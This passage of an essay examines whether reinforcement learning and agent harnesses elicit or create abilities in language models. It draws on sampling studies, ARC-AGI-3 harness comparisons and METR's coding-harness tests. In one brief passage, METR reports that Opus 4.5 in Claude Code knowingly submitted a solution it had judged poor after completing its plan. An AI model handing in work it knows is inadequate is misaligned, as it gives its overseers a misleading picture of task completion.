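If training only makes existing successes more frequent, a base model should be able to match the trained version when given more attempts. Yue, Chen and colleagues tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025), using mathematics, programming and picture-based problems on open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They gave the base and trained versions of each model the same instructions, without worked examples.

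The trained models did better on a single attempt, in some cases by nearly 30 points. As the number of attempts grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up, then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. On AIME 2024, a hard American school competition, the base model also solved almost every problem that the trained model ever solved.

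An invented test with two problems shows how the curves can cross:

| Model | Chance on problem A | Chance on problem B | Average score, 1 attempt | Average score, 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99% |
| Trained | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

The trained model is almost certain to solve A within a few attempts but never solves B, so its score stops at 50 per cent. The base model has a low but nonzero chance of solving each problem on any attempt, so its score keeps rising and overtakes the trained model's at 21 attempts.

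The formula explains why A improves but not why B gets worse. Under the ideal solution, a correct answer never becomes less likely, so the trained model should be at least as good as it was before at any number of attempts. But in real training the model makes only a few attempts per problem, and eight attempts at B would include a success only about 15 per cent of the time. All the problems also share the same parameters, so a change that helps with A can make the model worse at B.

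Yue and colleagues tested whether trained models fell behind only because their answers were less varied. Raising the randomness of those answers to the base model's level helped slightly, but the base model still did better when given many attempts. Training with 32 attempts per problem instead of eight also helped only a little. The loss of range is therefore a real weakness of these training runs, though other runs may avoid it.

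Someone who asks only once is better off with the post-trained model. The base model's 99 per cent is useful only to someone who can recognise the right answer among 200, for instance by checking each one with a program.

Two further results support the view that the solutions came from the base model. Yue and colleagues measured the probability that the base model would produce the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems, and it was as high as for the more likely of the base model's own solutions. With each of the six training algorithms they compared, the trained model's score on one attempt was more than 40 points below the base model's score on 256 attempts, so training had made only part of the base model's ability reliable.

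By contrast, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on reasoning written by the much more capable DeepSeek-R1, outperformed its base model by a wide margin at every number of attempts tested. Supervised fine-tuning can therefore extend what a model can do, because the examples may contain methods that the model would hardly ever find on its own. But DeepSeek-R1 acquired its own reasoning largely through reinforcement learning, so the question remains whether that training revealed its abilities or created them.

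### Getting the improvement without the training

A stronger test is to try to match the trained model without any rewards. Karan and Du (2025) did this in *Reasoning with Sampling* by changing only how a base model chooses its words. They raised the probability of each complete answer to the fourth power and rescaled, so an answer that was twice as likely as another became 16 times as likely.

The usual way to make a model less random adjusts the probabilities of each token separately, which has a different effect from Karan and Du's method of comparing complete solutions. Suppose that one opening step leads to a single solution with a probability of 40 per cent, while another leads to two different solutions with 30 per cent each. A token-by-token method favours the second opening because its solutions add up to 60 per cent. Karan and Du's method favours the first because its solution is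 more likely than either of the others. This helps when an attractive first step leads to many mediocre continuations.

Nobody can list every possible answer to calculate these probabilities, so Karan and Du approximate them. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. A program then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and keeps the old or the new version depending mainly on the probability the model assigns to each. After ten rewrites, the model goes on to the next block. The procedure needs no answer key or training, but it generates about nine times as many tokens as answering normally.

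For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics, the percentages of correct answers on one attempt were:

| Method | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 |
| Base model, less randomness per token | 69.0 | 51.2 |
| Base model, Karan and Du's method | 74.8 | 57.3 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5 | 53.7 |

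On MATH500, sampling from the base model with less randomness achieved two-thirds of the gain from reinforcement learning, and Karan and Du's method achieved 87 per cent of it. Comparing a trained model with a base model at its default randomness can therefore make training look much more productive than it was. Unlike training, Karan and Du's method also preserved the base model's success rate over many attempts.

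This is good evidence that the ability was latent, because almost no information came from outside. Karan and Du chose the fourth power because it worked best, but one number can't contain the answers to 500 problems. However, the method favours solutions that are already probable under the model, so it can't recover a correct solution that is less probable than a common mistake.

The programming results are weaker evidence against reinforcement learning than they appear, because Karan and Du compared their sampling method with models whose reinforcement learning covered only mathematics. Models trained on programming would have been a fairer comparison. One of the models they used, based on Phi-3.5-mini, fell from 21.3 to 13.4 per cent on HumanEval after the mathematics training, while the sampling method raised the model without that training to 73.2 per cent.

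Larger and newer base models also occasionally solve hard problems. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports that Nemotron-3-Super, a base model with 120 billion parameters, does so without worked examples. The evaluation uses many attempts, partly because base models so often get the format wrong. But the distinction between base and post-trained models has become less clear. The same report mentions a "reasoning stage" in developing the base model itself, so a recent base model's success may reflect deliberate training in reasoning.

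Other evidence also suggests that post-training reveals existing abilities. Morris and colleagues got most of the benefit of reinforcement learning on school mathematics by training just 13 numbers, too few to hold the mathematics. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by Shao and colleagues in which wrong or random rewards raised a model's accuracy. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the model can't have learned any mathematics from them. Training must have pushed it towards a habit it already had that happened to work.

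That habit may not have been reasoning. Morris and colleagues cite a 2025 paper that attributes unreliable results in this field to data contamination, meaning that test problems had got into a model's training text. If a model has memorised the answers to a test, almost anything that makes it more likely to recite them will raise its score. The ability would still be latent, but it would be the ability to remember those particular problems. Yue, Karan, Morris and their colleagues all relied heavily on the Qwen2.5 family, so contamination there could affect several of the main results.

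### Prompts in place of a thinking mode

Mathematics and programming are also only a small part of general intelligence. *NeuReasoner* (Javadov, Aitkazinov and colleagues, 2026) looked for other kinds of reasoning that prompts can bring out. It used Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters. Post-training gave these models a thinking mode that users can switch off.

Javadov and colleagues turned off the model's thinking and let it direct its own work through written instructions. At each step it chose one of four points of view, such as attention to wording or to what other people believe, and one of six moves, such as breaking up the question or checking an answer. The same model carried out the two instructions separately, read the results, and repeated the process until it was ready to answer.

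The models took seven psychology experiments, scored so that random choices get 0 and people get 1. They averaged 0.26 with thinking off, 0.92 with thinking on and 1.55 with the instructions. These averages are rough because a few extreme scores affect them strongly. For example, the smallest model scored 4.37 on one task. The instructions helped most with weighing evidence and learning from rewards.

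They did not match the thinking mode on two tasks. In one, the player chooses between slot machines whose payouts keep changing. In the other, the player earns more by inflating a balloon further but loses everything if it bursts. Both tasks require deciding how much risk to take as the results come in. Post-training may have improved this skill in a way that instructions for single decisions can't, although better instructions might.

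The method made 11 to 39 calls to the model per decision, so Javadov and colleagues checked whether the extra computation alone explained the gains. They gave the model the same number of calls and took a majority vote, or had it revise its answer repeatedly. On most tasks this recovered only part of the improvement. In separate tests of mathematics and programming, the largest model did about as well with the instructions as in its thinking mode. But the model could also use a Python interpreter in those tests, so the results don't show what it could do alone.

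Qwen3 keeps the parameter changes from post-training even when its thinking mode is off, so it is still not a base model. The experiment therefore shows that prompts can often replace the thinking mode, but it doesn't show that the base model had these abilities before any post-training.

### Making single steps reliable

The best argument that reinforcement learning creates abilities rests on the same fact as the argument against it, that training makes existing successes more frequent. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* that these gains compound in problems with several steps. If a model gets each of five steps right 30 per cent of the time, it will get all five right only 0.24 per cent of the time. If training raises the rate for each step to 70 per cent, it will get all five right about 17 per cent of the time. The model can then solve a problem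 it almost always failed before, without having learned any new kind of step.

Wang and colleagues tested this with four invented systems of calculation. One was a code for movements along a line, in which letters stood for digits in base seven. These systems were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training text. The researchers trained the models only on single operations, then tested them on two to five operations in a row.

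The trained models could reliably solve 22.6 per cent of the test problems that the original models had failed in all 128 attempts. Wang and colleagues counted a problem as reliably solved if a model succeeded in at least one attempt in eight, and the average success rate on the problems that met this standard was about 60 per cent. A model that did well at a problem's separate steps usually solved the whole problem too. The trained models also stayed ahead of the original models even with many attempts, unlike those in the experiments by Yue and colleagues.

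Wang and colleagues conclude that a model lacks an ability if it never succeeds despite exhaustive sampling, but their 128 attempts aren't exhaustive. In their example with five steps, a model would usually fail all 128 attempts but have a 91 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000. The ability would count as new if the model failed all 128, even though 1,000 attempts would probably show that it was rare but reachable. They also accepted only an exact answer in a box, so some of the earlier failures may have been due to formatting.

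Even so, the result exposes a weakness in the simplest argument for elicitation. In the earlier 20-step example, the base model finds a complete solution about once in a million attempts. Training that rewards only the complete solution, with β at 0.2, raises the success rate to 0.015 per cent. If the same kind of training rewards each step separately, the success rate for each step rises from 50 to 99.3 per cent. The model then finds the complete solution 87 per cent of the time, provided that it performs the steps as well in sequence as it does separately. Each step is plainly elicited, but whether to call the complete solution elicited or created depends on whether a million attempts would have been practical.

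The distinction has practical consequences for long tasks. A model that gets 99 per cent of steps right has less than a 1 per cent chance of completing a 500-step task without a mistake. At 99.9 per cent, the chance is 61 per cent. These figures are too pessimistic for most jobs, where some mistakes can be corrected, but a small gain in reliability can still determine whether a model can do a piece of work.

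Wang and colleagues also discuss work by Yuan and colleagues (2025), who argue that reinforcement learning can teach models to combine skills. A model that can apply each of two rules may still fail to apply one to the result of the other, and on their account training can add that ability. This is a stronger claim than that of Wang and colleagues, whose models did not practise combining skills and improved because the individual skills became reliable.

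The length of training may also matter. According to Du and colleagues, the 2025 project ProRL found that prolonged reinforcement learning can expand the range of problems a model can solve. This is compatible with the results of Yue and colleagues, who used shorter runs and left open whether more training would eventually take a model beyond the abilities of its base model.

Despite the gains in Wang's experiment, the Llama and Gemma models lost the ability to do some single operations they had previously done well, while the Qwen models mostly kept theirs. This can happen because training raises the average reward, which can increase even as a model gets worse at some tasks. Reinforcement learning can therefore extend some of a model's abilities and weaken others, which may be why different experiments seem to show opposite effects.

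### What changes inside the model

Test scores alone can't show whether a model reasons better or just presents its answers better. Du and colleagues examined both the scores and the internal activity of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small model that had already undergone some post-training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to something a person can recognise. They used the same autoencoder at every stage of training so they could track the same features throughout.

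Training strengthened features that respond to arithmetic signs, paragraph breaks and the start of new steps, and weakened others that respond to the people, objects and units in a problem. About 86 per cent of the total strengthening happened in the first 50 training steps.

The scores are consistent with this. Du and colleagues counted both the correct answers that the model had marked as final in the required way and all correct answers regardless of format. They also artificially strengthened the same features in the untrained model.

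| Model | Correct and properly marked | Correct in any format | Answer properly marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| After short training | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |
| Untrained, with features strengthened | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |

When only answers in the required format counted, training more than tripled the model's score. This overstates the gain in mathematical ability, because most of the increase came from answers that the model could already work out but had not put in that format. In one example, it correctly calculated the answer, 7, both before and after training, but only afterwards put it where the grading program could detect it.

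Longer training had a larger effect. After another 2,000 steps, accuracy in any format was 40.8 per cent, compared with 30.0 per cent for the untrained model in that comparison. Du and colleagues call this a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The gain may be smaller than it looks, since the percentages are consistent with a test of about 120 problems, and the difference would then be only 13 of them.

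They also looked at 29 school mathematics problems on which a related base model's most likely answer was wrong and the trained model's was right. The base model solved all 29 within 64 attempts, but its average success rate on a single attempt was already 23.5 per cent. These problems were fairly easy for the base model, so the result provides little evidence about whether post-training elicits existing abilities on harder ones.

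Comparing reinforcement learning with prompting gives a better idea of the limits of elicitation. On the school maths problems of GSM8K, adding worked examples to the prompt raised a base model's score from 39.6 to 74.8 per cent, close to the 76.0 per cent it reached through reinforcement learning. On the harder MATH-500, worked examples raised its score from 36.0 to 45.2 per cent, while training raised it to 61.4. The examples thus recovered nearly all of the gain from training on GSM8K, but little more than a third of it on MATH-500. A better prompt or sampling method might recover more, as Karan and Du's results suggest.

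Du and colleagues found a set of features that seems to matter for the arithmetic itself. Switching these features off in the trained model reduced its accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8 to 24.2 per cent, whereas switching off formatting features barely affected it. But forcing the arithmetic features on in the base model raised accuracy by only about 6 points, while training raised it by about 34. The features stayed active while the trained model worked but faded in the base model. So training had changed how the model sustains a calculation, and adding a fixed signal did not reproduce that change.

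These causal tests gave clear results only for the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They were inconclusive for the 3-billion and 7-billion models, although training strengthened similar formatting features at all three sizes.

### Lucky guesses, small models and tasks without a checker

Lucky guesses may explain some of the base models' success over many attempts. On AIME, where every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 2,048 blind guesses would include the right one 87 per cent of the time. Yue and colleagues took that many samples for the hardest AIME problems, so a correct final number alone would prove little. They therefore read the reasoning on problems that the models rarely got right. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems on GSM8K and, leaving out an unclear case, for five of six on AIME.

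Those checks make it unlikely that guessing explains the whole pattern, but they cover few of the hardest problems. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where lucky guesses are rare.

A more serious limitation is that the trained models had at most 32 billion parameters, and Wang's training lasted only 100 steps. Leading developers train much larger models for longer, often on tasks in which the model uses tools and responds to the results. Yue and colleagues themselves suggest that longer training and interaction with an environment might produce new abilities, because the model would get information that its own attempts could not supply. Their results therefore can't establish that post-training only made GPT-5.2 or Astra more reliable at what its base model could already do.

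A direct test would be to give GPT-4's base model thousands of attempts at problems that GPT-5.2 solves, and check the reasoning as well as the answers. If it solved most of them, OpenAI's later post-training would look mainly like elicitation. If it failed on nearly all, the case for creation would be much stronger, though better elicitation might still succeed. Outsiders can't run this test because OpenAI has not released the base model.

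Nearly all of the evidence also comes from tasks with a right answer. Karan and Du did test their method on general requests for help, and it beat the models trained with reinforcement learning. But that training had used only mathematics, and another language model judged the answers. On a task without a right answer, such as writing an enjoyable course, training can't reward a rare good attempt unless someone recognises it as good.

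## What harnesses, tools and extra computation add at run time

A harness is software that controls what input a model receives and what happens to its replies. Unlike post-training, it doesn't change the model's parameters. If a better harness raises a score, the model may already have had the ability, or the software may have performed part of the task.

### What happens between two model calls

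A model remembers nothing from one call to the next, so anything it needs to know about its earlier work has to be in the next text that the harness sends. On a long task, the harness therefore runs a loop:

1. It puts together the context, which contains the instructions, a list of available tools, a record of the work so far and the latest result.
2. The model writes some private reasoning and then a reply that asks for an action, such as running a program or making a move in a game.
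3. The harness carries out the action. It may check first that the request makes sense, and it may try again if something fails.
4. It adds the result to the record. When the record gets too long, the harness drops the oldest part or replaces it with a summary, which developers call compaction.
5. It calls the model again, and continues until the model finishes or uses up its budget.

METR's *Measuring Time Horizon Using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares four harnesses that differ in what they add to this loop. ReAct adds almost nothing. In Triframe, before every action, one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several copies propose actions, and others rate the proposals, and the best-rated action goes ahead. OpenAI's Codex is a simple loop with a better tool for editing files. Anthropic's Claude Code lets the model start helper copies of itself to search code or plan. Codex and Claude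 Code also give the model much longer instructions, including advice to keep a to-do list.

Some of these additions reveal more about the model than others. A record of past work contains only what the model has already seen or written. Triframe's ratings use extra computation, but they come from the same model. A code interpreter supplies fast and exact calculation, which the model may lack. Instructions that contain a programmer's ideas about how to solve the task resemble the French–English dictionary that Greenblatt and colleagues would not allow in a prompt.

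### How ARC-AGI-3 works

The ARC-AGI-3 games, described in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), show how much the record alone can matter. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The first level is easy enough to teach the basic idea without instructions, and later levels combine what the player has learned. The designers used no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and tried to avoid any resemblance to existing games.

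Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered a game for the test only if at least two of them finished it on their first attempt. So when the foundation says that humans can solve every game, it doesn't mean that one person could solve them all.

The score depends on how few actions a system needs. For each level that it finishes,

level score = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the system took and h is the number a typical successful person took. A system that needs twice as many actions as the person gets 25 per cent, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and a cap limits the reward for beating the human figure. A score of 63 per cent therefore need not mean that a system solved 63 per cent of the games. It would get about the same score if it finished every level with 26 per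 cent more actions than the person.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5 per cent.

### One model, two scores

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised the official harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also dropped the oldest material once the record passed 175,000 characters. One picture of the grid has 4,096 cells, so a record of that length holds at most about 42 pictures, and some games run to hundreds.

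OpenAI then kept the model's reasoning and compacted old material instead of dropping it, as it does in its own products. With these changes, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, raised its score on the 25 public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent while writing a sixth as much text.

In September ARC Prize ran Astra both ways on 55 games that it doesn't publish. Its standard harness lets a model carry forward whatever notes it chooses to write. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, keeps the model's hidden reasoning between calls and uses compaction. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results for six settings of how much the model reasons:

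| Reasoning effort | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
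| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

OpenAI's published score rose from 98.6 to 99.9 per cent around the launch. The table suggests an innocent explanation, since the lower figure matches the run at maximum effort and the higher one matches the run at high effort. Choosing the best of six runs does inflate a model's reported score, but here only by about a point.

The adapter cost less at every setting, so higher spending on computation doesn't explain its better scores. More reasoning mostly helped a great deal with the standard harness, presumably because the model had to reconstruct so much at every move, but it made almost no difference with the adapter. Even the cheaper runs were expensive compared with human testers. The 99.9 per cent run cost about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game, plus $5 for each game they solved.

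Most of the gap between the two harnesses seems to come from games that Astra couldn't finish with the standard harness. ARC Prize counts 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses. If ARC Prize ran all 80 public and unpublished games at all six settings, there were 480 combinations, and Astra solved about a third of them with both. The adapter runs must have solved nearly all the combinations, so the standard runs probably left most unfinished.

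### Whether the adapter revealed the ability or supplied it

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* credits the software, noting that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the adapter than with maximum reasoning in the standard harness.

But the adapter adds no information about the games. It only returns what Astra has already seen and thought, or a summary of it. It also works far less well with a weaker model. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 per cent with much the same settings, on public games that are easier than the ones Astra played. If the adapter were solving the games, Sol should have solved them too.

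Comparing the model with people also supports using the adapter, because human testers kept their thoughts from one move to the next, and a test that erased them would have measured something else. Live Science reports the complaint that the adapter is proprietary and rival developers can't use it, but other companies can have their own adapters. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8 per cent in the standard harness and 97.5 per cent with an adapter.

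The case for the standard harness is that it gives the model everything it needs and lets it decide what to write down. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to succeed under those conditions. Keeping good notes is a real ability, and models differ in it. Faisal reports that by December 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2 per cent in the standard harness, ahead of OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra at 70.3 per cent, although GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with its adapter. GPT-6.2 Astra can evidently solve the games, so its lower score in the standard harness must be mostly because it is less able to write down what it will need.

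So the adapter revealed Astra's ability to work out unfamiliar games, and made up for a weakness in deciding what to remember. Which score to use depends on the question. But the adapter accounts for only part of Astra's success. In the standard harness alone, the best score rose from 0.5 to 62.7 per cent within six months, a bigger change than the adapter made.

The usual explanation of the gap may also be incomplete. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra's score still rose from 35.2 to 96.7 per cent. If that setting really turns private reasoning off, the adapter had none to keep, and the improvement must have come from how it handled the rest of the record. ARC Prize's scores combine the two features, so they can't show how much each contributed.

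### Harnesses built for particular puzzles

The adapter is a general-purpose way of managing memory. Other harnesses contain more of their designers' knowledge, so the foundation keeps their results off its official leaderboard. To demonstrate an extreme case, the foundation released a harness that scores 100 per cent on every public game by replaying human players' moves.

It also reports a more informative trial, in which the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then ran these harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. One harness, from Duke University, lets a model write Python code to search its own history. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game, TR87, but stayed at 0 on another, BP35.

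The foundation concludes that success with such harnesses doesn't carry over to unfamiliar games, but its own example is mixed. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three games the researchers had worked on, and the harness worked on TR87 but failed on BP35. The TR87 result shows that Opus 4.6 could perceive the grid and choose good moves, although it scored zero without help. These two runs don't show whether the model failed on BP35 because it lacked the ability or because it needed a different harness. The idea behind the Duke harness is still in use. Alexis Fox, one of its builders, and her co-authors won first prize for a paper in the foundation's 2026 contest with a system that keeps a complete history and lets the model search it with code.

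*Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*, from the software project Strands Agents, reports that score for Claude Opus 5 in the project's own harness, compared with 30.16 per cent on the official leaderboard. The official figure comes from unpublished games. If the 99.95 per cent comes from public games, the comparison exaggerates the effect of the harness, because those are easier and developers can study them beforehand.

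When a model uses tools, it can be unclear how much of the result to credit to the model. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which lets it run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to find its way, others to handle combat and predict the guards' patrols, and another to check its predictions against what it saw. ARC Prize treats the result as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because human testers had no code interpreter. That is fair as a comparison with people, but Astra wrote these tools itself, and the harness supplied only a place to run them. A maze solver written in advance by a programmer would have been much stronger evidence of outside help.

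Results on the older ARC-AGI-2 puzzles show how far a specialised system can get. Each puzzle gives a few examples of how one coloured grid turns into another, and the solver must apply the same rule to a new grid. The winning entry in the 2025 contest scored 24 per cent with a model of only 4 billion parameters. Its team had trained the model on artificial puzzles and used test-time training, which adjusts the parameters on a puzzle's own examples before the model answers. Faisal reports that in 2026 the winner reached 91.25 per cent, and a model with 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 per cent on the public leaderboard.

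A model that small can hardly have broad general intelligence that the right software could unlock, so its developers must have built in the puzzle-solving ability. Large commercial models may also have been trained on similar puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, the model's reasoning used the test's usual code for turning numbers into colours, although the prompt had mentioned neither the test nor the code. Gemini 3's training data probably included many such puzzles. So a high score from a model in a harness doesn't by itself show that the harness brought out a general ability.

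### Programming, where the harness often matters little

Many people expect Codex and Claude Code to get much more out of a model than a bare loop does, because companies have put a lot of work into them. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested this using its time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that a model completes 50% of the time.

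METR found no clear difference between the harnesses. To see how much could be due to chance, it repeatedly resampled its results at random. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7 per cent of these samples. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5 per cent, which suggests Codex may be worse, but neither difference was statistically significant. Giving Opus 4.5 four times as many tokens in Claude Code barely changed the result.

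The commercial harnesses may have been at a disadvantage because their makers designed them for users who check in on the work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a run by offering to do more, although no user was there to reply. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code once completed a four-step plan, identified the solution as poor, and submitted it anyway. METR suspects that having ticked off the steps made the model less likely to revisit them. METR also tested GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had adapted for Codex, which might have done better.

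Other comparisons have found similar results. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, switching the same model between harnesses changed the share of programming tasks it solved by no more than 8 percentage points, but the number of tokens it used per solved task varied by up to a factor of 40. A harness can therefore greatly change how many tokens a model uses to solve a task, even when it has little effect on whether the model solves it.

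Newer harnesses aren't reliably better either. *Don't Blame the LLM* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an experiment with one fixed model in 35 successive releases of Qwen Code CLI, a programming harness. The model solved between 23 and 39 per cent of the tasks, depending on the release, with no significant upward trend. There were only 50 tasks, so some of that variation is probably chance.

These results are more consistent with Astra's than they seem. The programming harnesses all keep a usable record of the work, and the files the model edits also record what it has done. Further refinements to these harnesses add little. The standard ARC-AGI-3 harness removes something basic, and restoring it makes an enormous difference. A new harness is therefore likely to bring a large gain when the old one lacked something the model needed, but the next harness is unlikely to bring another gain of that size.

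### Measuring a harness in training computation

A 10-point gain in programming and a 10-point gain in mathematics can't be compared directly. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose that a developer trains a model with an amount of computation C and then improves it with a tool or harness. If a model without that improvement would need computation C′ to do equally well, then

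compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C

Their clearest example is Toolformer, a 6.7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and other tools. On tests of facts, arithmetic and dates, it beat GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters and took about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain on those tests is therefore equivalent to more than a 20-fold increase in training computation. Teaching the model to use the tools took about 0.1 per cent as much computation as its original training.

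Harnesses can produce gains of a similar size but often cost more to run. LATS, a harness in which a model explores several solutions and learns from its mistakes, produced a gain of more than 10 on a programming test but used about 80 times as much computation per answer. Having a second model choose the best of 100 solutions to a mathematics problem produced a gain of more than 26, at 200 times the cost per answer. Such methods make sense for one important problem, but someone with millions of routine questions would do better to pay for a larger training run.

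A gain of 20 matches the effect of 20 times the training computation only on the task measured. A calculator helps a model with arithmetic and little else, while a larger training run usually improves it at many things. Davidson and colleagues took their figures from other people's experiments and could often give only a lower limit. On tests where larger training runs hardly help, the gain looks enormous even when the improvement is small, because matching that improvement by scale alone would take a huge amount of computation.

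Nobody outside OpenAI can calculate the gain from Astra's adapter, because that would require a series of similar models with known amounts of training. As a rough comparison, GPT-5.6 Sol with retained reasoning and compaction scored 38.3 per cent on the easier games, while Astra without the adapter scored 62.7 per cent on the harder ones. On this test, replacing Sol with Astra would therefore have raised the score more than those two settings did.

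Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, included gains of this kind in a forecast in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He called them "unhobbling" because he thought simple limitations, such as having to answer at once or having no tools, kept models from using abilities they already had. He expected these gains to add to those from more computation and better algorithms.

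Unhobbling often happens only once. Asking a model to reason step by step began as a prompting technique that outside researchers used, and OpenAI later trained its o1 model to do it unasked. The ARC Prize Foundation expects the best general ideas in harnesses to end up inside commercial models in the same way. A forecaster who adds gains from harnesses to gains from the next model can therefore count the same idea twice.

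### Whether only orchestration is missing

People who think AGI needs only better software around existing models call the missing part orchestration. They think today's models would form a generally intelligent system, without further training, if software gave them lasting memory and suitable tools, divided up their work and checked the results. Strands Agents similarly writes of "how much intelligence gets left on the table without a harness".

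Astra's scores are good evidence for part of this view. A model that seemed to fail at many games could play nearly all of them once the software stopped discarding its thoughts. METR's results are evidence against the broader claim that models lack only orchestration. If that were true, models should do much better with the most carefully developed harnesses than with a bare loop, and on METR's tasks they didn't. Defenders of the view can reply that nobody has built the right harness yet, but that is a prediction, and it needs evidence other than the existing harnesses.

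Critics also dispute that memory is a matter of software at all. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists memory, exploration, planning and choosing goals among the new AI capabilities that ARC-AGI-3 would require. Hendrycks and colleagues also treat long-term memory as an AI capability. But the adapter depends on both software and the model. Software stores the reasoning and passes it back, while the model has to produce reasoning worth keeping and use it later, which OpenAI's training prepares it to do.

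The dispute is easier to judge once remembering is separated from learning. Notes are enough when a person could write the lesson down. Astra kept very compact notes on the games in a kind of algebra it invented. A single line recorded where an object was, how long each moving part was, or which parts to extend and shorten and in what order. This worked because each game is a small closed world with fixed rules, so a page of symbols can hold everything about it.

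Much of what people learn at work is hard to put into words. A new mechanic, for example, can write down the opening hours, the best supplier and the known faults of each engine. But learning to hear which part is worn takes hundreds of engines, and she couldn't explain to a colleague how she does it. A model could store hundreds of recordings and look up the most similar ones, which might or might not work as well. As the store grows, the harness also has to choose what to show the model, and choosing well may require the judgement the model was supposed to acquire.

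This is the argument for continual learning, in which a system keeps changing its parameters as it works. The winning ARC-AGI-2 entry of 2025 shows that a model can still change after ordinary training has ended, since it used test-time training to adjust its model to each puzzle. But a puzzle comes with several examples and their exact answers, which everyday work seldom provides. Further training can also damage what a model already knows, as happened to some of the models Wang and colleagues trained. A developer who wants a model to learn for months therefore has to solve problems that better note-keeping doesn't address.

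ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test this kind of learning. The standard harness carries a model's notes through a single game, and the score doesn't measure whether playing 50 games makes the next one easier. A better test would give people and models the same long series of related jobs, allow the models unlimited notes, and compare how quickly each group improved. If the models kept pace with the people for months, orchestration would be enough for that work. If the models improved at first and then stopped while the people kept improving, that would be strong evidence that something was missing from the models themselves.

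## Whether people can draw more out of a model by working with it

A person can give a model some of what a harness can't. For example, a mechanic who hears which part of an engine is worn can tell the model, which can then find the repair instructions. Exchanges like this lead some users to conclude that general intelligence already exists in a person and a model working together, rather than in the model alone. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Is AGI Already Here But We Are Not Yet Present?*, a user wonders whether AGI is "something that forms in relation". Researchers have published more careful versions of the idea.

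### Intelligence as a property of groups

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that human intelligence already belongs to groups more than to individuals. They say earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of connecting minds, not from better brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy stored it in institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts didn't understand their effect on the wider economy, so the accounting system was more capable than he was. They expect the next leap to come from "human-AI centaurs", mixed groups in which one person may direct many AI agents or one AI may serve many people.

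The experiments they cite tested single models. They and their collaborators found that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 write debates between several points of view into their reasoning, and that encouraging these debates made the answers more accurate. Since a model can produce these debates without a person, the results are little evidence of what people add. Agüera y Arcas also thinks that models are generally intelligent by themselves, so his case for AGI doesn't depend on their working with people.

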